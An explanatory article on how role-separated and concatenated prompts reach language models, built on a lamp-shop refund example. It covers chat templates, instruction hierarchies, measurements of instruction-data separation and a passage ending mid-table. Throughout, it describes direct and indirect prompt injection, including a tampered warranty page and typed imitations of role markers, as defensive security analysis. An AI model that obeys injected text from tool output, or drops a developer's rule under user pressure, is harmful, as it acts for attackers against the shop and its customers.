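# Role-separated and concatenated prompts in language model applications: security, control and auditability

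## How messages become the text a model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Each time an application such as a shop's support assistant or a coding tool calls the model, it has to send everything the model needs: standing instructions from the company behind the application, the user's question, the conversation so far and often a relevant web page or file. Together these make up the prompt, which developers format in one of two ways. In a role-separated format, the application sends a list of messages, each labelled with the role of the party it comes from (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). In a concatenated prompt, the application joins instructions, user input and history into one string or one message.

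The parties who supply these pieces of text don't have equal authority. A shop wants its refund rule to hold whatever a customer types, and neither the shop nor the customer wants the assistant to follow instructions it finds in a web page. When an assistant does something odd, an engineer will also want to know which piece of text led to it. So the format could matter for security, for control of the model's behaviour and for tracing failures. How much it matters isn't obvious, because both formats are turned into a single sequence of tokens before the model reads them.

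### Tokens and the single string

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses only this sequence of numbers, t₁ to tₙ, and its trained weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. The model keeps no memory between calls (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026, *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*), so the application must resend any history that matters with each call.

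*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares a chat window with the input that the model receives for the same conversation. The window shows distinct turns, but the model receives one continuous string that joins the system message, the user's messages, the tool output and the model's own earlier replies. Anyone who edits that string changes the conversation history the model receives, and a deleted turn leaves no trace in the next call.

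### One conversation in three forms

For example, an online lamp shop might have a support assistant whose developer has set one firm rule, that refunds are available only within 30 days of delivery. A customer has already asked how long delivery takes and been told three days. The customer now asks whether they can return a lamp that arrived six weeks ago and whose switch has failed. To help answer, the agent software (the program around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its history) fetches the manufacturer's warranty page from the web.

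As a list of messages, this conversation has six entries, each with one field for the role and another for the content. The entries are a developer message with the refund rule, a user message and an assistant message from the earlier exchange, a second user message with the new question, an assistant message in which the model requests the warranty page, and a tool message with that page.

A rule called a chat template then turns the list of messages into a single token sequence. Most templates follow the same plan, and one of the best documented is harmony, the format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's guide to harmony (2025), a message begins with a reserved token, number 200006 in the vocabulary, followed by a short header with the role's name. Token 200008 separates the header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. For tool output, the header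 names the particular tool instead of the role. For the model's own output, the header also names a channel, which separates private reasoning from text meant for the user.

After the last message, the template adds the beginning of an assistant message. The model continues from there and ends with one stop token if it has finished its answer or a different one if it is calling a tool.

The table sets the two results beside a concatenated prompt for the same conversation.

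| Piece of the conversation | In the list of messages | After the chat template | In a concatenated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | Content of a developer message | Ordinary tokens inside a frame of reserved tokens, with "developer" in the header | Opening paragraph |
| Earlier question about delivery | Content of a user message | Same frame, with "user" in the header | A line after the typed word "Customer" |
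| Earlier answer, three days | Content of an assistant message | Same frame, with "assistant" and a channel in the header | A line after the typed word "Shop" |
| New question about the lamp | Content of a second user message | Same frame, with "user" in the header | Another line after the typed word "Customer" |
| Warranty page | Content of a tool message | Same frame, with the tool's name in the header | A paragraph under a typed heading |
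| Place for the reply | None | An opened assistant message without content | The typed word "Shop" and a colon |

The two right-hand columns both show a run of text with labels in it. Role separation still adds three things: reserved tokens, training on those tokens, and a structured record that stays in the application.

### What role separation adds

Reserved tokens are vocabulary items that ordinary typed text should never produce. They are usually numbered after the ordinary vocabulary, so if that has 128,000 entries, the reserved ones might start at number 128,001 (Yeung, 2026, *Inside the Prompt*). The tokenizer first turns the content of each message into ordinary tokens, and the software then joins the pieces and puts reserved tokens between them. A customer who types the exact characters of a boundary marker therefore produces only ordinary tokens. In Yeung's demonstration on GPT-4o's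 tokenizer, the header that opens a system message is three tokens when the software inserts it and thirteen when the same characters arrive as typed text.

The middle one of those three tokens, "system", is an ordinary word with the same number, 17360, in both versions. Harmony also uses an ordinary word for the role's name in the header, and only the tokens around it can't be produced by typing. Yeung, writing for the security firm HiddenLayer, adds that many models respond to typed imitations of their markers anyway, but gives no rates.

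A reserved token gets its meaning from training. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from the internet, which doesn't enable it to hold a conversation. Yeung gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which responds to a plain greeting by continuing the text. Developers then fine-tune the model on many conversations formatted with the chat template. They include conversations in which a user tries to get around the system message and the example answer still follows it. These are meant to teach the model an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from higher-ranked roles prevail when instructions conflict.

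Roles differ in rank and also in what the model is trained to do with their text. According to Ye and colleagues, developers leave user and tool tokens out of the training score. The model has to use these tokens but never predict them, whereas it must learn to write assistant tokens well. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without harmony, which shows how closely a model can depend on its template.

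People and other software can use the structured record, but the model never receives it. In the shop's list, the refund rule and the warranty page are separate entries, so a program can pick out either without guessing where it ends. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, specifies that the application sets the role field and the model does not generate it (OpenAI, 2025). Under the same document, a developer may send assistant messages that no assistant wrote, and OpenAI may insert system messages that the developer doesn't know about. The declared role of a piece of text can therefore differ from its provenance, or true origin.

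A developer who sends concatenated prompts could also store the parts separately, but the format doesn't require this, and the string sent to the model doesn't mark where each part begins and ends.

### From typed labels to harmony

Concatenated prompts came before role-separated ones. In 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, a developer who sent the model an arithmetic problem might get back another problem instead of an answer, because the model continued the text. Ye and colleagues describe how people worked around this by typing a label for the user before the question and a label for the assistant after it. The model then filled in an answer, because its pretraining data included plenty of written dialogue. With ChatGPT in 2022, software began inserting the labels as markers that users cannot change.

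In ChatML, the convention OpenAI published in 2023, each message begins with an opening token and a role name and ends with a closing token. Many providers use their own variants, and Yeung considers the exact tokens largely irrelevant. More roles were added as needs arose. The tool role was first used for the results of simple function calls and is now the channel through which agents receive everything from outside. Models that reason before answering got a separate place for their reasoning. Ye and colleagues think nobody planned any of this as a system, which may help explain why roles now do so many jobs at once: they show which messages take priority, mark text that may be hostile, and separate the model's own words from other people's.

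Harmony followed in August 2025. Its guide describes five roles, three channels and seven reserved tokens. *Chat Template Description*, in the manual for the fine-tuning toolkit XTuner, contrasts Harmony with the conventional template of system, user and assistant roles, to which gpt-oss adds a developer role.

That addition has made the word "system" ambiguous. In the May 2024 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) described the developer role as "formerly 'system'" and called its own messages "platform". By October 2025, OpenAI was using "system" again, but for its own messages. In harmony, the system message contains the model's identity, the date, the reasoning effort and the built-in tools, while the developer message contains what most people would call the system prompt. From here on, "system message" means the message in which a developer or a provider sets standing instructions,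 whatever a given interface calls it.

### Three kinds of concatenation

Comparisons of "separate" and "concatenated" prompts can mislead, because developers concatenate in at least three ways, and each gives up something different.

With a completion prompt, the arrangement used with GPT-3, the application sends one string and the model continues it. No chat template is applied, so no reserved tokens surround the shop's refund rule, the customer's question or the warranty page. Peleg Pelc and colleagues treat such an interface as a single message whose role is "none". A model without chat training has never learned to use reserved tokens, while a model with chat training receives a prompt unlike the conversations it was trained on.

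In a different and nowadays probably more common case, the application calls a modern chat interface but puts everything into a single user message, with typed labels such as "Customer" and "Shop" to separate the parts. The chat template wraps the whole message in one set of reserved tokens, so the model receives the refund rule, the history and the warranty page all as user text. Some developers use paired tags in the style of XML, a markup language, instead of plain words. Yeung reports that models follow instructions laid out this way much better than plain prose, because their training data contained a lot of XML. The tags are weak boundaries, though, because they consist of ordinary tokens that a customer can type or a web page can contain. Tags organise text within a role without adding a new one, and they are just as weak inside a system message, which is where Yeung mostly discusses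 them.

A chat template can also concatenate messages by itself. Some templates have no place for a system message and put its text at the start of the first user turn. Google's Gemma 3 has such a template, so a system message and the same words at the start of the user's message can reach the model as identical input. This kind of concatenation is the easiest to overlook because the application's record still looks role-separated. The shop's developer gives the refund rule its own entry in the message list, and the application stores that list, but the template then merges the rule with the user's question. An experimenter who moves an instruction from the system message to the user message of such a model may therefore leave the model's input unchanged.

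For a model with open weights, anyone can check for this by rendering the list and reading the result. With a hosted model, the provider renders the list, and the developer normally sees only the list and the reply.

### How the interfaces differ

The large providers use the same general scheme but differ on where they put standing instructions and tool output. Peleg Pelc and colleagues count four roles in current interfaces: system, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI's interface matches these most closely, but adds a developer role. It puts standing instructions in a message in the list and tool output in a separate message.

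As of 2025, Anthropic's interface for its Claude models took the system text in a separate field from the message list, which had only user and assistant messages. A tool's result went back to the model as a labelled block inside a user message. Google's Gemini interface also had a separate field for system text. Its names for the two sides were "user" and "model", and function results went back to the model as a labelled part of a turn.

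For the shop, the manufacturer's warranty page would be a tool message with one provider and a labeled block in a user message with the others. The label still identifies the block as tool output, and each provider's software can convert it into the markers its models learned. But the role field alone doesn't reliably show where text came from. A program that sorted a Claude conversation by role would group the manufacturer's page with the customer's questions.

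### Who outranks whom

The published rules for which instructions take priority are based on these roles. OpenAI's rules are the more explicit. Its October 2025 Model Spec has six levels of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed sections of the Model Spec only | Bans on seriously harmful help |
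| System | Sections of the Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Rules OpenAI sets for a product or an age group |
| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults in the Spec | The refund rule |
| User | User messages and some defaults in the Spec | The question about the lamp |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can displace | Tone and style |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool messages, quoted or untrusted text in any message | The earlier answer and the warranty page |

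OpenAI also says the model should first collect every candidate instruction from the Spec and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like a mistake. Instructions in tool output are candidates only if someone with authority delegates to that output, as when a user asks the model to follow the steps on a particular page.

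In the lamp example, with separate roles, a customer who insists on a refund after six weeks is a user in conflict with a developer, so the refund rule stands. If the shop instead pastes everything into one user message, the rule and the customer's demand have the same rank. The provision about later messages doesn't help, since there is only one message. If the developer forgot to put the warranty page in quotation marks or otherwise mark it off, its text counts as a candidate instruction too. The published ranking no longer helps, so the model has to judge from the wording what the text as a whole is meant to achieve. That may well be good enough, since a capable model can usually tell a shop's policy from a customer's complaint.

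Separate roles don't remove the need for such judgement. In one example in the Spec, a user pastes in an article that ends with a stray instruction the user probably never noticed. The whole message has the user role. In OpenAI's preferred response, the model does the task the user asked for and checks before acting on the stray instruction.

OpenAI announced the current edition, reorganised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives OpenAI's own summary: OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct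 the work subject to both. Harmony's guide ranks the roles slightly differently, with system first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. It places the assistant's earlier words above tool output, while the Spec gives neither any authority.

Anthropic takes a looser approach in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which it describes as a holistic account of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses the text in training. The constitution names Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users as the parties whose instructions count. It gives them trust in roughly that order, but the order is not strict, so users keep certain protections that operators cannot remove. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

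Both documents describe intended behavior but don't enforce it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an interface rather than an implementation. The Spec deliberately omits internal token formats and aims to be zero to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs won't always match the constitution. The rankings in both documents apply to messages, but the model receives tokens, and only training teaches it to follow the rankings.

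### Prompt injection and how researchers count it

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model follow text with little authority as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer of the lamp shop who talks the assistant out of its refund rule using only the message box. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes through a third party's material, such as a document, an email or a web page, and the user may be the victim. For example, someone could tamper with the manufacturer's warranty page, and the shop's assistant could follow the instructions added there, even though neither the shop nor the customer had done anything wrong.

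A message format can help against direct attacks by separating the developer's text from the user's, and against indirect attacks by separating tool output from all text that has authority. A format that separates system text but pastes retrieved pages into the user message makes only the first separation.

Researchers measure resistance to attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and who makes it. A defence with a low rate per attempt can still be poor against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1% and k = 100, that is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from failures, which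 makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

Test sets with a fixed list of attacks tend to make a model look more secure than it is, for the same reason. Ye and colleagues cite work in which skilled people attacked leading models of late 2025 with success rates near 100%, even though those models scored almost perfectly on standard prompt injection benchmarks. They also cite a May 2026 test with automated attacks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed 11% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 25% of the time. They expect people who adapt their attacks to succeed more often.

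## What a format can guarantee in theory

Attack success rates vary with the model, the attacker and the number of attempts, but some properties of a prompt format hold for any model and can be worked out without experiments.

### Text that can't be split again

The lamp shop's software might build a prompt by writing the developer's instructions, a space and then the customer's text.

| | Developer's instructions | Customer's text |
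|---|---|---|
| Case A | Answer politely. Reply in French. | Where is my lamp? |
| Case B | Answer politely. | Reply in French. Where is my lamp? |

Suppose an application joins a shop's instructions and a customer's message into the string "Answer politely. Reply in French. Where is my lamp?" In case A, the shop wrote "Reply in French" as a rule that the customer can't waive. In case B, the customer wrote it as a request. A person or model that receives only the string has to treat both cases alike and will be wrong about one of them. Knowing how shops usually write helps a little, but if 70% of such strings come from case A, the best possible guess is still wrong 30% of the time. A more capable model can't do better, because the string doesn't show who wrote the French instruction.

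NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2016), a US government cryptographic standard for computing digital fingerprints of data, notes that the pairs ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") both become "abcd" when joined. The standard prevents this ambiguity by writing the length of each piece in front of it. A program can then read the first length, take that many characters, and read the next length.

Typed labels don't guarantee that different conversations produce different strings. A single message in which a customer types "Customer:" partway through can produce the same string as two separate customer messages.

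### What reserved tokens add

Reserved tokens mark boundaries as unambiguously as NIST's lengths do, because the content can't contain them. A program that scans the sequence for these tokens finds exactly the boundaries that the software inserted, so it can rebuild the list of messages. This means that different lists can't produce the same sequence. In case A, "Reply in French." comes before the token that closes the developer's message, while in case B it comes after the token that opens the customer's message.

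This works only if the tokenizer turns typed imitations of the markers into ordinary tokens. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that some tokenizers don't. The template also has to mark each message separately, which Gemma 3's template doesn't do for system text. The program recovers only the boundaries that the application declared, so it can't find where a warranty page pasted into the user message begins and ends.

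### Why a database can enforce the boundary

A boundary that a program could find protects the shop only if something acts on it. Databases show what that looks like.

The shop might look up orders by surname using SQL, the standard language for database commands. If its software pastes the surname into the command, the name O'Brien causes an error, because SQL uses an apostrophe to end a piece of quoted text and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. When attackers exploit this confusion, it is called SQL injection.

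The standard fix is a parameterised query. OWASP, a software security organisation, explains in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that the developer defines all the SQL code first and passes in each value later. The database then treats whatever the customer types as a name to look up. OWASP strongly discourages pasting the text into the query and neutralising its special characters instead, because nobody can guarantee that this stops every attack.

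A language model has no comparable step, because the reserved tokens are simply part of the sequence from which it predicts the next token. It combines information from earlier tokens through an operation called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the result at a given position as a sum of two parts:

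update = Σ (trusted tokens) αⱼvⱼ + Σ (untrusted tokens) αⱼvⱼ

vⱼ is the information from token j, and αⱼ is the weight it gets. Training can teach a model to give the warranty page's instructions little influence, and the reserved tokens help it tell which text is which. But nothing in a standard model forces that influence to zero, and the shop still wants the model to use the page's facts.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains the difference by noting that SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from data, whereas natural language has none and models are trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. This is true of the text inside messages. The reserved tokens that frame the messages do have a simple grammar, but the model doesn't run a parser on them.

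In September 2022, GPT-3 prompts were plain strings, with no syntax to separate instructions from user input. This worried the software engineer Simon Willison. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he hoped that providers would offer a clean separation and wanted formal research showing that it could give solid protection. Providers have since introduced separate roles, but formal research hasn't shown that they give solid protection.

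The comparison with databases also fails because a surname is only data, while a customer's question is supposed to influence what the assistant does. Some SQL input affects what a command does too. OWASP notes that some parts of a command, such as table names, can't be passed as parameters, and advises developers to choose them from a fixed list. A shop can't use this approach for customers' questions because it can't list them all in advance.

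### The "inherently confusable deputy"

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning about comparing the two attacks. Its author, a technical director named only as David C, thinks that engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar cure for prompt injection and may build unsafe systems as a result. David C argues that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, since there is "only ever 'next token'". Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

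David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that has special powers and can be tricked into using them for someone who doesn't. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, it is such a deputy, because it has the shop's authority to pay out money and takes requests from people who lack that authority. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the risk can only be reduced.

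The advice that follows is mostly about limiting damage. Designers should assume that an attacker could get direct access to any tool the model can call, and should restrict those tools with ordinary code. They could also reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In the lamp shop, the refund tool could itself check the delivery date. A customer might still talk the model into promising a refund, but the tool wouldn't pay it. This protection works equally well with role-separated and concatenated prompts.

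Training can still lower the risk. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), training a model on conflicts between roles raised its average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. David C agrees that training and marking data can make attacks harder, but warns against products that claim to stop them. So the disagreement is mainly about how much risk is acceptable. A shop that might lose the price of a lamp can accept a failure rate that would be reckless for an assistant with access to a company's bank account.

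### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two papers from 2026 attempt formal proofs of the argument. Both rule out a guarantee, a weaker conclusion than it may sound.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, consider a system that sends trusted and untrusted text to a model in one stream of tokens and relies only on those tokens and the model's computation to tell commands from data. They argue that for any such system, some text exists that gets an untrusted passage treated as a command "with non-zero probability". Their proof is a sketch that relies partly on attackers imitating role markers. A tokenizer that handles reserved tokens properly prevents exact imitation, so this step doesn't apply to a well-built role-separated format. The stronger point is that the model's response to the markers is learned, and nobody can check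 it on every possible input.

The "non-zero" condition is also easy to meet. If software samples from all possible next tokens, every reply has a non-zero probability, with or without an attacker. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce attack rates and that not every deployment will be compromised.

Pant and colleagues start from a stricter requirement, that decisions such as whether to refuse or to call a tool should depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. The requirement is necessary for security but not sufficient, because a model that obeyed every instruction on a web page, however it was encoded, would meet it.

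Their argument begins with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.9, even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time.

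The two kinds of text must overlap somewhat at the model's input, because the word "the" starts out as the same list of numbers in the refund rule and in the warranty page. In later layers, each word's representation also reflects the tokens before it, including the reserved ones, so the two kinds of text could in principle become completely distinct. Pant and colleagues assume that they don't, citing successful attacks on existing models. They add that finite training can't certify a model's behaviour on infinitely many encodings of the same request. That is a good reason to doubt any promise of perfect security, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for a particular model.

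The theorem doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, that block attention between them, or that leave tool permissions to an outside program. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends research on similar designs, and describes role labels as useful but not a "hard security boundary".

### The instruction hierarchy as a formal rule

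If the format can't enforce a ranking of roles, the model has to learn one. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed such a ranking at OpenAI because models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and third parties. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, state the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i's instructions allow, then

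- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they don't

Each role narrows the set of allowed responses, but only when something remains.

In the refund example, suppose replies can differ in three ways: whether they grant the refund, whether they are short or long, and whether they recommend the manufacturer's repair service. That makes eight possible replies. The customer wants a refund and a short answer, and the warranty page contains an instruction for readers to recommend the repair service.

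| Role | Instruction | Replies it allows | Replies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Nothing relevant | All 8 | 8 |
| Developer | No refunds after 30 days | 4 without a refund | 4 |
| User | Give me a refund | 4 with a refund | 4, since none overlap |
| User | Keep it short | 4 short ones | 2 |
| Tool | Recommend the repair service | 4 with the recommendation | 1 |

The remaining reply is short, declines the refund and recommends the repair service. The table treats the customer's two requests separately, which fits Guo and colleagues' prose explanation that the model ignores conflicting instructions. But their formula has only one set per role, so applied literally, it would discard the request for a short answer along with the demand for a refund.

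The last row shows the weakness of a rule that only settles conflicts. No instruction with more authority conflicted with the warranty page's recommendation, so the recommendation stood. An attacker who edits a web page may also want something that no higher instruction forbids, and the rule won't prevent that. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter, because it gives tool messages no authority unless someone delegates it.

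If the developer puts everything into one user message, no reply satisfies both the refund rule and the demand for a refund. The user role's set is then empty, so the formula allows all eight replies.

### Measuring separation

How well a model keeps instructions and data apart is a matter of degree, and Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure it. They treat a model as a function g(s, d) with two inputs, the instructions s and the data d. They then add a probe x, a short unrelated request, to one input or the other and compare the results:

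sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how different two distributions of responses are. A model that separates well should carry out the probe when it is among the instructions and merely process it when it is in the data, which gives a high score. A model that joins its inputs scores exactly 0 because, as in the French example, s + x followed by d is the same string as s followed by x + d.

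Nobody can compute the full average, so the researchers check the output for a word that shows the model answered a probe, which is a question placed either among the instructions or in the data. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score counts only the probes the model answers among the instructions, and is the share of those it leaves unanswered in the data. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes among the instructions and 60 of those 80 in the data, it scores 20/80, or 25%. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes it answers among the instructions, here 80%.

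On 9,160 such tests, with instructions in the system message and data in the user message, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The score is also hard to interpret. Gemma-2B scored highest, but it had no separate system role, so the researchers used typed labels instead. It also had the lowest utility, 36.7%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate instructions from data better partly because they struggle to do two tasks at once.

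Wording also made a large difference. A prompt that told GPT-4 which part was data raised its score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had helped write the tests. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

The researchers point out that models are trained to respond to users, so answering a request in a user message isn't clearly a mistake. The probes are also harmless and the score is an average, so a model could score very well and still fail against an attacker who searches for the rare inputs that work.

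The measure has since helped test a change to the models themselves. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks every data token instead of only the edges of a message. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. For data tokens, ASIDE takes these numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so the same word is represented differently in data and in instructions. The application decides which text counts as data, and nothing written in that text can change the marking.

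After ordinary fine-tuning with no attack examples, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for models that marked the two parts only with special tokens and a written explanation. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect prompt injection, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

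## Controlled comparisons of the same instruction in different roles

Most developers can't change the model itself, as ASIDE does, and can only choose where in the prompt each instruction goes. Researchers have tested the effect of this choice by moving an instruction from one role to another, without changing its wording, and comparing the replies. Some models follow a developer's instruction much more often when it is in the system message, some follow it less often, and a few show hardly any difference.

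### One conflict, with and without separate roles

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the question. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as "Hello" versus "Greetings" as the opening word, or plain English versus JSON, a structured data format. They ran the pairs on eight open-weight models, using 50 everyday tasks such as explaining how photosynthesis works, and a program checked which instruction each reply followed.

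First they gave each model one instruction at a time, in either the system message or the user message. Every model complied at least 94% of the time, so the instructions weren't too hard. They then created the conflict in two ways. In one, the system message contained one instruction, and the user message contained the opposite instruction and the task. In the other, a single user message contained both instructions and the task. They also tested each pair with the instructions swapped, so that a model's tendency to follow one instruction more than the other couldn't distort the result.

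The researchers call the difference between these two arrangements the System Authority Delta:

delta = S − F

S is the share of replies that follow the system message's instruction rather than the user's. F is the share that follow the first instruction when both instructions are in one user message. Both shares come from prompts that state the instructions plainly, without appeal to authority or urgency.

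Google's Gemma-4-31B has a delta of +0.45, which means the developer's instruction wins 45 more of every 100 conflicts when it has its own system message (S) than when it comes first in a shared user message (F). S can't be more than 100%, so F can't be more than 55%. With a shared message, then, the developer's instruction did not clearly win in at least 45 of every 100 conflicts.

For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the delta is −0.29, meaning the model followed the developer's instruction in 29 fewer of every 100 conflicts when the instruction had its own system message. A developer who wanted this model to obey a formatting rule would have done better to put the rule in the user's message.

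| Model | Developer | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Google | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Google | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | −0.29 |

The delta measures how much the system role adds, not how reliably the model follows the developer's instruction. A model that followed the instruction in 90% of conflicts under both arrangements would have a delta of zero, and so would one that followed it in 10%. The overall rates therefore matter too. Across all the wordings the researchers tried, the share of conflicts in which the model followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

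The effect of those wordings varied widely between models. A system message that claimed absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 27 percentage points over a plain one, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. When the user's message was openly adversarial, the two Llama models followed the system message at most 2% of the time, while Gemma-4-31B still followed it in most cases. The models that gained from the system role in a polite disagreement also resisted a hostile user better. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity during these conflicts and found that even Llama-3.1-8B represents which message the model will follow.

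### Models whose template removes the system role

Gemma-3-27B's delta is only +0.02, probably because its chat template merges system text into the user's turn, which makes the two arrangements nearly the same input. This gives the experiment a rough baseline for the delta when the format makes no real difference. Gemma-4-E2B's delta of −0.03 is about as small, so it probably reflects no effect.

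Gemma-3-27B also commented on the contradiction in 34% of its replies to conflicting prompts, far more than the other models did. However, the template had already removed the label that could have indicated whose instruction should take priority.

The published template for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also lacks a marked system role. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who studied how reliably models obey system messages, found that it puts the system text at the front of the conversation without any tokens to identify it. R1 did worse on all their benchmarks than a much smaller Llama model that they had trained to follow system messages. They suspect that obedience to system messages wasn't a priority for DeepSeek. If so, R1's training may explain the poor results just as well as its template does, and comparing whole models can't separate the two effects.

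Even where the template does keep roles apart, the experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues doesn't show how a completion prompt would compare, because the shared-message arrangement still puts the message inside the model's chat template. The experiment also tests only instructions about format, style and wording, and a model could treat a refund rule or a safety rule differently.

### Moving rules when nobody disagrees

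When a shop's customers ask questions, they usually aren't trying to override the developer's list of rules. The only issue then is whether the model follows every rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether putting such a list in the system message helps.

Five models had to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules never changed: a word count, a number of paragraphs, an exact first word, an exact last sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The same block of rules appeared either in the system message or, with the system message left empty, in the user message before the essay task. A program checked every rule.

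Eliav found that moving a block of 160 rules from the system message to the user message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 5.1 points for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The same change lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 1.8 points for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

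The smallest of these differences, 1.8 points, may be noise. Each placement had 80 essays per model at this number of rules, which is too few to establish a difference that small if each essay counts once. Eliav's confidence intervals seem to count the 12,800 rule checks instead. Checks on the same essay aren't independent, because a model that loses track of its rules will usually break many of them at once. The differences of 5 points or more are more convincing but still deserve some caution.

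Gemini Flash's loss also shows up in the fitted curves. Its compliance began to fall sharply at about 82 rules when the block was in the system message and at about 46 when it was in the user message. For Claude Haiku, that point rose only from about 98 to about 104. Placement advice that worked for one of these models would reduce compliance in the other.

The number of rules mattered far more than their placement. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, no model followed them all more than occasionally, wherever they were placed. Mu and colleagues saw a similar decline in 2025 when they added conditional rules to the system message of a text adventure game. With 20 rules, all five models they tested were close to complete failure, even though no user was working against the rules. The real system messages they collected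 had about five testable rules on average.

Mu and colleagues also adapted an older test in which a user's message contains a task and constraints, such as a required length. They moved the constraints into the system message and left the task in the user message. Models that followed constraints well in a user message didn't always follow them well in a system message.

### Earlier evidence from merged messages

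*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also compares role-separated prompts with a single message. Its nine tasks include following format rules, translating text, guarding a password and using tools. The benchmark tests each task in three arrangements. The first merges all the instructions into one user message, the second distributes the same instructions over their proper roles without any conflict, and the third includes an instruction in a lower-ranked role that contradicts one in a higher-ranked role. The table gives average scores for six of the 13 models tested.

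| Model | Merged into one user message | Separate roles, no conflict | Separate roles, conflict |
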